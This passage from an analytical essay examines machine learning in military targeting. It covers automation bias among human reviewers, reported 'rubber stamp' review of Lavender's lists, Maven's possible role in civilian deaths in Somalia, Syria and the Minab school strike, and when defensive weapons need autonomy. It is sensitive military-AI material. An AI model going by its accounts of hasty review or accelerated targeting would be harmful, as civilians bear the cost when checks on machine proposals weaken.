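Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real procedures for detecting threats. No participant in any of these studies risked killing anyone, answered to a commander, or reviewed targets for more than ten hours straight. Each worked alone, whereas several people usually review a real target. They may catch one another's mistakes, or each may assume that someone else has checked.

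Half of the advice was also wrong, and a military would presumably withdraw software that bad. Better software saves more work, but its remaining errors may be harder to catch because analysts have less reason to check each result closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

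How readily people accept a machine's answer also depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical dilemmas, participants were wary of the machine. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None reported following it blindly, though few people would describe their own decisions that way. Someone who refuses moral advice from software may still believe it when it labels a shape as a launcher, and that label may settle most of the moral question before anyone has considered it.

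### "Accept, accept, accept"

Evidence from real operations is thinner and consists mostly of individual accounts. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later changed his mind. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding, even though commanders still make the final decision.

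One man's story can't show how common this is, or that he was wrong to accept the proposals. If 97 of every 100 proposals are real targets, a careful reviewer accepts about 97 of them and looks much like someone who has stopped reading. If only 47 are real, as with the better detector in the earlier example, accepting proposals at the same rate would be alarming. To know whether he was reviewing carefully, one would have to know how many bad proposals he rejected. It is more worrying that he couldn't see why the software had chosen a target, because that left him little to go on except its past record.

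### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known report of hasty review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) wrote that the system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants and potential targets for assassination. UPI (2024) cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000.

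According to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and didn't require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., possibly the same man, who said that verification took "just a few seconds".

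Checking that a person is male shows almost nothing about whether he is a militant. According to Ynetnews, sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested 90 per cent accuracy. If this means that nine in ten of the 37,000 people it marked were militants, about 3,700 were not. Checking their sex would remove any women among those 3,700 but leave every man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas.

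The number of names does not explain the haste either. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 14.4 minutes each, the 20 reviewers in the opening example would need 37 days. That is a long time in the first weeks of a war, but an army could assign more reviewers or start with the most important names. If the reports are right, commanders chose to have many targets quickly. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews recalled constant pressure from superiors to supply more targets.

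The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, according to The Washington Times (2024), and that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's reply to the Guardian, which describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. In the same reply, the military says it directs its strikes only at military targets and operatives.

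The dispute is partly about wording, since software that cross-references sources can also produce a list of suspects. The two sides also contradict each other about the rules. Even where the rules require a check, tired officers may spend only 20 seconds on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, but judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

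Kahn and colleagues go further in the military's favour. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their reading, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. If so, the crucial judgement came when a commander decided how sure the army had to be, before any reviewer saw a name. Such a decision applies to thousands of people at once, and ten more minutes per name would not correct it unless reviewers could apply a stricter standard.

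### Dividing the decision on purpose

Defenders of the software argue that it can give people more time to think. Cukor's claim that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data supports this. If that held for a 14.4-minute review, only 26 seconds would go to analysis. A reviewer given a complete file and 2.9 minutes, a fifth of the total time, would have more than six times as long to think. But collecting evidence is partly a way of checking it, and a reviewer who reads only what the software has put in the file may never see a report that contradicts the file's contents.

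DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, offer a more deliberate division of labour. The three US Air Force officers reject the choice between leaving decisions to algorithms and leaving them to people, because a decision has parts:

1. List the alternatives, such as attacking a missile battery from close range or from far away.
2. List the possible results of each.
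3. Estimate how likely each result is.
4. Decide how much each result is worth, including the lives it may cost.

They would give machines the first three steps, with occasional human help, and keep the fourth for people. Commanders would state their values as numbers. A commander might give 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and deduct 500 for losing a fighter jet. Sinking two carriers and losing two jets would then score the same as sinking one carrier and losing none, and a commander who thought that was wrong would need to change the numbers.

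This has a real advantage, because it makes commanders say openly what they would sacrifice for a target. But it depends heavily on the machine's probabilities. Suppose a commander gives 100 points for destroying a launcher and deducts 400 for hitting a fuel tanker by mistake, and the software puts the chance that a vehicle is a launcher at *p*. An attack has the expected value

100*p* − 400(1 − *p*)

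This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. If the software reports 0.9, the attack is worth 50 points and should go ahead. But if the detector was not trained on this type of tanker and the true figure is 0.7, the attack is worth minus 50. The commander's values are the same in both cases, so reviewing them again would not reveal the mistake. Somebody still has to check the machine's estimate. DeWees and colleagues let people correct biased estimates, but they want such corrections to be marginal and consider probability "an arena best left to machines".

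They also suggest that commanders could set the values in advance, so that systems can act at machine speed when necessary. Nobody would then judge the individual target, so the proposal would no longer be a way to free time for that judgement and would become a case for autonomy in critical functions.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, doubt that people can write down all their values beforehand. Software may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target and still miss a reason to spare him that any decent officer would notice. Engineers could program that sensitivity if they could put it into rules. The argument is philosophical, and a defender of the software could reply that frightened or exhausted officers miss such reasons too. It still shows what a points system would leave out, and why a person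 should look at the particular case when there is time.

### Remedies

Training is the most commonly recommended remedy. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, call for practical guidance and training to keep human judgement at a high standard, and Wood and Rebera want training in practical judgement as well as in the technology. The West Point results are encouraging but cannot isolate the effect of any course. The multi-country survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more, in which case a one-hour briefing could do harm. But it compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. A proper test would randomly assign soldiers to different kinds of training and then give them some wrong advice.

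Software could also show how uncertain it is. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public hardly reacted. The correctness of the advice was random, so the tested adviser was right no more often than the other. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets were matching their trust to the evidence, but the cadets were responding to a label, which would help them in the field only if it were true. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and designs that make users verify the output themselves work better.

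Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompting people to stop and think reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. Software could require a period of thought before it shows its advice, or show the advice only on request. This benefit may not carry over to targeting. In the drone experiments, participants had already answered before the robot spoke, and they still gave way in most disagreements. Answering first is apparently not enough when people have nothing to check their answer against. Delay also uses up time to act. Two minutes is a tenth of the time available against a launcher that stays exposed for 20 minutes, and more than a ship's crew can spare with a missile approaching.

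A cap on volume would limit proposals to the number that staff have time to review. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, 20 reviewers can do 1,200 in a day, and the headquarters would pass on no more than that. None of the experiments tested a cap. It would protect the time for review without ensuring that reviewers used it well, and if the software chose which 1,200 proposals to keep, its errors would affect the list before anyone saw it. Commanders under pressure for more targets could also raise the cap or shorten what counts as a review. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing orders tell staff to trust software more than it deserves, the organisation is at fault, and training individual operators will not fix the problem.

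A headquarters could measure whether any of these remedies work by slipping known false proposals into the queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from attacking them. If it adds 50 a day and reviewers approve 10 of them, they are missing a fifth of the planted errors. The headquarters could then lengthen the reviews, or reduce their number, and see whether that share falls. The test would take some of the reviewers' time, and it would cover only the kinds of mistake someone had thought to plant.

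## Has machine learning made strikes more accurate or less harmful to civilians?

Advocates of machine learning in targeting usually promise better strikes as well as faster ones. Lewis expected machines to be more accurate than people, too. A Palantir spokesperson said in 2026 that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

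Machine learning could plausibly make strikes less harmful to civilians. A commander may not know that a building on the target list became a clinic last year, but software can compare every aim point with current lists of hospitals and schools, and repeat the check just before the attack. Software can also search the edges of a video frame while the crew concentrates on the middle. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later said that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, but that a viewer would notice the child only if looking for one. A detector trained to find children might have alerted the crew in time.

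Speed can help civilians too. A bus has less time to pull up beside a launcher if the missile arrives five minutes after the last check rather than an hour. Staff who find a target sooner can also use the time saved to check it again. But these benefits depend on how the military uses the software. A detector trained only on launchers will not detect a child, and commanders may prefer to spend the saved time on more targets.

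### Hitting the aim point and choosing the target

Engineers call a missile accurate if it lands where the crew aimed it, whether or not the target was legitimate. Suchman argues that advocates of automated targeting systematically confuse hitting a chosen point with choosing a legitimate target, and that getting better at hitting the point cannot remove doubts about the choice of target. She builds on *Inventing Accuracy*, Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance. Those missiles were aimed at known military installations, so accuracy meant reaching the right spot from thousands of miles away. Suchman says that in counterterrorism, by contrast, the US military relies largely on behaviour and on racial or ethnic profiling to decide who is a threat.

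An invented example shows how much the choice of target matters. Suppose a detector is right about 95 per cent of the vehicles it labels as pickup trucks, 40 per cent of the pickup trucks in the area carry fighters, and 98 per cent of missiles hit what the crew aimed at. If the military attacks every vehicle labelled as a pickup truck, about 37 per cent of its strikes hit fighters (0.95 × 0.40 × 0.98). A perfect detector and a perfect missile would raise this only to 40 per cent. If better intelligence let the military choose pickup trucks of which 60 per cent carried fighters, about 56 per cent of strikes would hit fighters, even with the original detector and missile.

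Suchman also discusses a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in which US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans. Crews, analysts and ground troops had worked together to make a positive identification of a threat, and they got it wrong. She quotes the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who thinks sharper vision is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when viewers already feel that the people on screen are dangerous. This is some reason to use software, which has no such feelings, but the crews could not have learned from labels such as "person" and "vehicle" whether these people were a threat.

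### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Finding out whether software reduces harm requires looking at what happened to people after militaries began using it. Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase with US special forces, in December 2017. By then, the United States had been fighting al-Shabaab and other insurgents in Somalia for over a decade. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, examined alleged US strikes before and after that month. The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table gives the investigation's figures as reported by Bot Mutiny, along with deaths per strike calculated from them.

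| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the additional strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

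The higher risk per strike could be partly due to chance. One in seven is about 9 of the 64 strikes, and one in five is about 31 of the 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap this wide would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. These changes could have produced more strikes, and more deaths per strike, without any new software. They began during the "before" period, which combines roughly 16 months under the strict rules with 8 under the looser ones. Monthly counts would be more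 informative than two-year totals because they could show whether the rise began in the spring of 2017, too early for Maven to have caused it.

Comparing deaths per strike doesn't solve the problem either, because Maven was partly meant to find more targets. If it worked as intended, some of the additional strikes, and the deaths they caused, are part of its effect. Outsiders cannot tell how many, because the Pentagon classifies the number of Maven-assisted strikes. According to the investigation, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

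The number of deaths is also disputed. In 2020 US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties. The Intercept (2020) found that AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports of American and allied attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. The two acknowledged victims, a woman and a child, died near El Buur in April 2018, four months after Maven arrived. AFRICOM first announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to correct this, according to The Intercept (2019). AFRICOM has since acknowledged six civilian deaths in all, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Guardian figures in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?").

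Airwars' records are more plausible than AFRICOM's early denials, but the people collecting the data changed about halfway through the "after" period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If the later researchers found reports that the earlier ones would have missed, recorded harm would rise even if actual harm did not.

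Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The figures don't establish that Maven increased harm either, but they are some evidence against a large benefit. If Maven had halved deaths per strike, other changes would have had to multiply them by about 2.6 to produce the recorded rise. Maven's early models performed poorly in unfamiliar terrain, so even a reliable result for 2017 to 2019 might not apply to current software.

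### A vehicle near Barisha

An attack in Syria in October 2019 is a clearer example of how a correct detection can lead to harm. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, and most American surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The attack also blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

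The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it has never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, when Manson's book appeared, so earlier public debate did not take it into account.

The software worked as its designers intended, detecting a vehicle near the raid that people had overlooked. If the vehicle had carried fighters coming to defend al-Baghdadi, advocates would rightly cite the alert as a success. But detecting a vehicle does not reveal whether its occupants are farm workers or reinforcements, and a commander in the middle of a raid has little time to find out. If Barakat's account is right, the correct detection exposed three civilians to helicopter fire that they might otherwise have escaped.

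One attack doesn't show how often this happens. A fair count would also include the nights when a similar alert revealed a real ambush, or when a crew held fire because the alert showed civilians nearby. The military has published no such count.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and ruled out a stray missile meant for the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite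 possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The main error was that American files still listed the school's site, which had once belonged to the compound, as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate school entrance. Images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. The Los Angeles Times reports that one analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the outdated intelligence to MIDB, an older targeting database, and MARS, the AI-powered platform meant to replace it.

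Commanders may also have ignored alerts that some records needed rechecking. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. CNN's sources said commanders set them aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated the records for mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached every fixed site.

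AI's part is less certain. Singh reported in March 2026 that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. Most of the later information comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unreleased investigation to reporters. They told the Los Angeles Times that the site was entered into the Maven Smart System under its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. With Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in minutes rather than hours. The officials said some staff at Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

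According to the officials, the software helped move a false record through the process quickly, and people trusted the result. Staff working on paper from the same database could have made the same mistake, though they might have had more time to notice it. None of these accounts describes a detector mistaking a school for a barracks.

According to the officials, staff relied on software for a warning that never came, while CNN reports that there was a warning and commanders overrode it. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but both can be true, because the software could have flagged that the record was ten years old without flagging that the site was now a school. The two problems need different remedies. Better alerts would help staff who trust the software too much, but they would not stop a commander who has decided not to wait.

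The number of targets alone does not explain the haste. If checking each site against recent imagery and public sources took two hours, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts could have checked the first day's roughly 1,000 targets in just over eight days, well within the 30-day build-up of forces. Staff may have had to check many more sites than were attacked, but Minab was a fixed site that had looked different from the air for about a decade.

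After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up teams that map where civilians live and propose ways to attack that put them at less risk. Hegseth had also cut roughly 90 per cent of the staff in some of these teams, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have caught the error.

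The UN mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the attack was a war crime. A criminal court would require a higher standard of proof. The mission said the failure to update the databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The White House dismissed the findings, and the Pentagon said its own investigation was continuing. In October 2026 Pentagon officials planned to withhold their report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

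Lewis proposed checking buildings against a database for cases almost exactly like Minab. The school operated openly, and one analyst had already recorded the change. Connecting the two American systems might have been enough, even without machine learning. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. This supports the claim that software can protect civilians, but the military had used Maven to prepare thousands of targets before Palantir added the function.

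### Gospel and the production of targets

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) uses surveillance data to propose targets, mainly buildings, whereas Lavender lists people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview later that year that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the new system produced 100 in a day, and that the military attacked about half of them. Daily output would then have risen more than 700-fold, though a day during a war is a poor comparison with an ordinary year.

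In *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay for 4S, a society of scholars who study science and technology, Suchman argues that supporters of targeting software had promised accuracy, but that in the bombing of Gaza the aim became destroying targets faster. She cites Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari, the Israeli military's spokesman, who acknowledged that the emphasis was on damage, not accuracy. Suchman argues that speed has become a substitute for validity, so a long list of targets counts as a success even though outsiders don't know how the data behind it is validated.

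In a November 2023 statement on its website, the Israeli military said that Gospel makes a recommendation to a human analyst, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Such a match would be reassuring if the analyst worked from separate evidence before seeing the recommendation, but an analyst who starts from the machine's file might agree with it because of automation bias.

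When Suchman wrote, the Palestinian death toll was approaching 30,000 and roughly 70 per cent of Gaza's buildings and critical infrastructure had been destroyed. She concludes that the promise of AI-enabled accuracy is a "confabulation". The death toll alone does not prove this, for much the same reason as in Somalia. According to the Israeli intelligence sources she cites, the military had also loosened its limits on bombing non-military targets and on expected civilian casualties. Those changes would probably have increased civilian deaths however good the software was.

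Suchman's worry about volume is justified even if the software lowers the error rate. A military that attacks 100 targets a day with a 4 per cent error rate hits four wrong targets. If new software lets it attack 1,000 a day with a 1 per cent error rate, it hits ten, and so kills people by mistake more often.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A proper study would therefore have to measure civilian harm both per strike and in total. It should also record what the strikes achieved, since a military that reaches the same goal with half as many strikes may harm fewer civilians even if each strike is no safer.

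The study would need a record of every strike, including those that harmed nobody. Each record would show whether staff used machine learning and for which step, which rules applied, who gave approval, and the weapon, place and time of day. The time of day matters because it can affect how many civilians are harmed. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries and found that night attacks produced the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, explained that forces may find it easier to locate a target at home at night, when the family is there too. Software that helped forces find people at home could therefore make identification more accurate but lead to strikes that kill more of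 the targets' relatives.

With such records, researchers could compare a command that received the software with one that did not while both worked under the same rules. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the shares of strikes that harmed civilians in the first command before and after the software arrived, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the shares in the second command over the same periods, the estimated effect is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

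Suppose the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 14 to 20 per cent in a command that used the software, and from 14 to 22 per cent in one that did not. The software would then appear to have reduced that share by two percentage points, although a before-and-after comparison of the first command alone would suggest an increase of six. This method assumes that the two commands would have followed the same trend without the software. According to Manson, Maven reached Somalia, Iraq and Syria in the same month, so none of these campaigns can serve as the comparison without the software for the others.

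An experiment would give stronger evidence and need not remove any existing safeguard. After staff had approved a list of targets in the usual way, software would check a randomly chosen half against recent imagery and lists of schools and hospitals. Investigators who did not know which targets the software had checked would then count the civilians harmed. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 15 to 10 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, the study would need nearly 700 strikes in each half. The Somalia comparison had 217 in total over four years, but the Iran campaign would have been large enough. The military could start more cheaply, and without risk to anyone, by mixing the files of past mistakes with those of sound targets and testing whether reviewers catch more of the mistakes when they use the software.

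Some of the necessary documents exist. The Pentagon investigated the El Buur strike, and The Intercept published the report (Pulitzer Center, 2023). But AFRICOM stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026). In October 2026 Congress was negotiating a defence bill, and the Senate's draft would require the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Those reports would allow a comparison only if they recorded which software staff had used and the Pentagon released the same information about strikes that harmed no civilians.

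## Can soldiers be protected without autonomy in critical functions?

Autonomy in critical functions is necessary for a task only if there is no way to do the task, without unacceptable expense or harm, while leaving the decision to attack to a person. This is a stricter test than whether autonomy would help. The result also depends on how one describes the task. Shooting down rockets without waiting for approval requires autonomy by definition, but concrete shelters, earlier warning or a different site for the base might keep rockets from killing people there without it.

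People can get the answer they want from the test by choosing what counts as an "acceptable cost". Someone who accepts no extra risk to soldiers will find autonomy necessary almost everywhere, while someone who accepts any number of losses will never find it necessary. Anyone answering honestly therefore has to state how much more harm results from leaving the decision to a human, for example how many more rockets get through and how many people they kill.

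### Moving people out of danger

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that distance protects soldiers, regardless of who or what decides to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) points out that remote-controlled weapons already take soldiers off the battlefield, because the operator can decide whether to fire from a safe place. Its main example is the armed drone, although it concedes that militaries have used drones in ways that raise many concerns. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Altmann and Sauer belong, proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a 2010 meeting in Berlin, according to the politics blog Duck of Minerva. Such a norm would still allow armies to use remote-controlled weapons.

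Sentry guns can protect soldiers while leaving a person in control of the fire. Experts at the ICRC's 2016 meeting discussed Sentry Tech, an Israeli gun mounted on a pillbox. Its sensors detect a person and alert an operator at a distant control station, who decides whether to shoot. The army no longer needs a guard at the fence, and it doesn't have to remove the operator to respond in time. Someone running at 5 metres a second from 500 metres away takes 100 seconds to reach the gun, so the operator has time to study the picture and see whether the person is a farmer or wants to surrender. The ICRC's background paper lists a South Korean sentry gun that can also attack autonomously, but a participant said that a person launches its attacks by remote control.

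Some protection involves no force. Armour stops fragments, and a sensor that detects an approaching vehicle gives soldiers time to take cover. Longer-range weapons let their crews stay further back. However, armour adds weight, and a crew that is further away may see less. Remote operation needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and operators near the front can come under fire.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

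The largest trial of this approach is under way in Ukraine, where small attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs, but the robots also evacuate the wounded, clear mines and carry out some attacks. *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of units using them had risen from 117 to 230 by early June.

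Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that about 95 per cent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation, and only 2 per cent are combat. The brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. Its robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. If each soldier carried 30 kilograms at a time, moving 300 tons on foot would take about 10,000 trips.

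Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh made a 64-kilometre journey and brought him back alive. Losing six rescue teams would have been unacceptable. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, another robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way to collect a casualty, along a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. A drone hit the robot, but the wounded soldier survived.

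The mission figures don't show how many lives the robots have saved. Units earn points for each successful mission and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to make and log many short trips. Some of these trips would not have been made if a soldier had to make them, and flying drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions. A better measure would be casualties per ton delivered, before and after the robots arrived. Still, if robots replace soldiers on even a fraction of those 10,000 trips, they keep many people off a very dangerous road, and they don't need to select or attack anything to do so.

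Armed robots have also made some assaults less dangerous. In May 2026, National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified Russian position with drones and ground robots and sent no soldiers in, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* describes later Russian reports of an attack by 28 armed robots. A Ukrainian robot commander with the call sign Grek told News Anyway that machines can handle the most hazardous parts of a mission while people provide "judgment, control, and responsibility", though he was describing his own work and practice may vary. Bidochko mentions a robot with a machine gun and an "AI-assisted targeting system", which could mean anything from steadying the aim to choosing the target.

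Ground robots protect soldiers only while the supply of robots lasts. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that these losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The figure of 4,000 is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. But losing many robots could plausibly have this effect, and Ukraine could face the same problem. It would then need more robots or safer routes, neither of which requires a weapon that chooses its own targets.

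### Seventeen seconds

Remote control cannot protect everyone, because the enemy can still fire at operators, mechanics and ships' crews. The case for autonomy is most convincing for defence against incoming weapons.

Suppose an enemy fires a rocket at a base from 5 kilometres away, and it flies at 300 metres a second. It arrives in about 17 seconds. If the radar needs 4 seconds to detect it and the defending weapon needs 3 seconds to intercept it, about 10 seconds remain for a decision. If 20 rockets arrive together and one person must decide on each, that leaves half a second per rocket. More generally, with *n* objects that fly at speed *v* from distance *D*, the time for each decision is

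(*D*/*v* − detection time − interception time) / *n*

A drone at 150 kilometres an hour takes 120 seconds to cover the same distance. Detection and interception again take 7 seconds, which leaves a person 113 seconds for one drone, or only 5 to 6 seconds each for 20. That is enough time to look at a picture. With 100 drones, the person has about a second for each.

Whether autonomy would help against the rockets depends on how many weapons the base has. Suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to approve each interception, a gun can fire at one rocket every 3 seconds, and every shot hits. The table shows how many of 20 rockets the base would stop.

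| | One gun | Twenty guns |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each interception | 3 | 3 |
| The system fires without individual approval | 4 | 20 |

Removing human approval stops only one more rocket when a base has one gun, because the gun itself is too slow, but it stops 17 more when the base has twenty. A base with one gun would gain far more from shelters, or from a radar warning that gives people nearly 13 seconds to lie down or reach cover.

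Other arrangements offer limited help. Twenty operators could take one rocket each, but the base would need all twenty at their screens day and night, and someone would have to assign the rockets. Detecting the rockets twice as far away, which is possible only if the enemy fires from at least that distance, would still leave only about 1.3 seconds per decision. Shelters protect people but not parked aircraft, and a ship's crew cannot leave the ship. If the base must stay where it is and the attacks are large, autonomy in critical functions passes the test.

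A tank crew has even less time. A grenade fired at 200 metres a second from 100 metres away arrives in half a second, too soon for anyone to approve a response. More armour is the obvious alternative, but a tank can carry only a limited amount.

### How these defences work

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot air defence system can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that several close-in defences take around six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode.

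A land-based system called C-RAM uses technology similar to that of Phalanx to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. According to the ICRC's experts, a radar detects an incoming object, and a computer estimates its path and aims the gun. The computer also receives updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where it may fire. The bullets destroy themselves if they miss, so they don't fall on people below. A commander decides when to switch the system on, watches it and can switch it off.

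The equivalent on armoured vehicles is called active protection. Israel's Trophy has a radar that detects approaching missiles and grenades. The crew normally activates Trophy for a whole journey, but it fires small metal balls at a missile or grenade only if its computer calculates that the weapon will hit the vehicle.

With any of these systems, a supervisor who notices a mistake can prevent the next burst but will often be too late to stop the current one. When participants at the ICRC meeting asked whether people had enough time to intervene, a speaker replied that C-RAM operated for limited periods. That limits how often a mistake can happen, but it doesn't give anyone more time to correct one. The speaker also said that C-RAM had no reported incidents of harm to bystanders in 11 years. This is better evidence of safety, though it comes from someone presenting the system's merits.

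Many of these defences follow rules written by engineers and involve no machine learning. A radar measures an object's position several times a second, and a computer can use those measurements to calculate its speed and course. A simplified rule might be to fire if the object is moving faster than 200 metres a second and will pass within 50 metres of the ship. Engineers can write that rule without thousands of labelled photographs, and can work out exactly which measurements will trigger it. Participants at the ICRC meeting thought that learning systems would be much harder to predict, especially if they kept adapting after deployment. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to give these defences autonomy in critical functions, but a poor reason to use machine learning in them.

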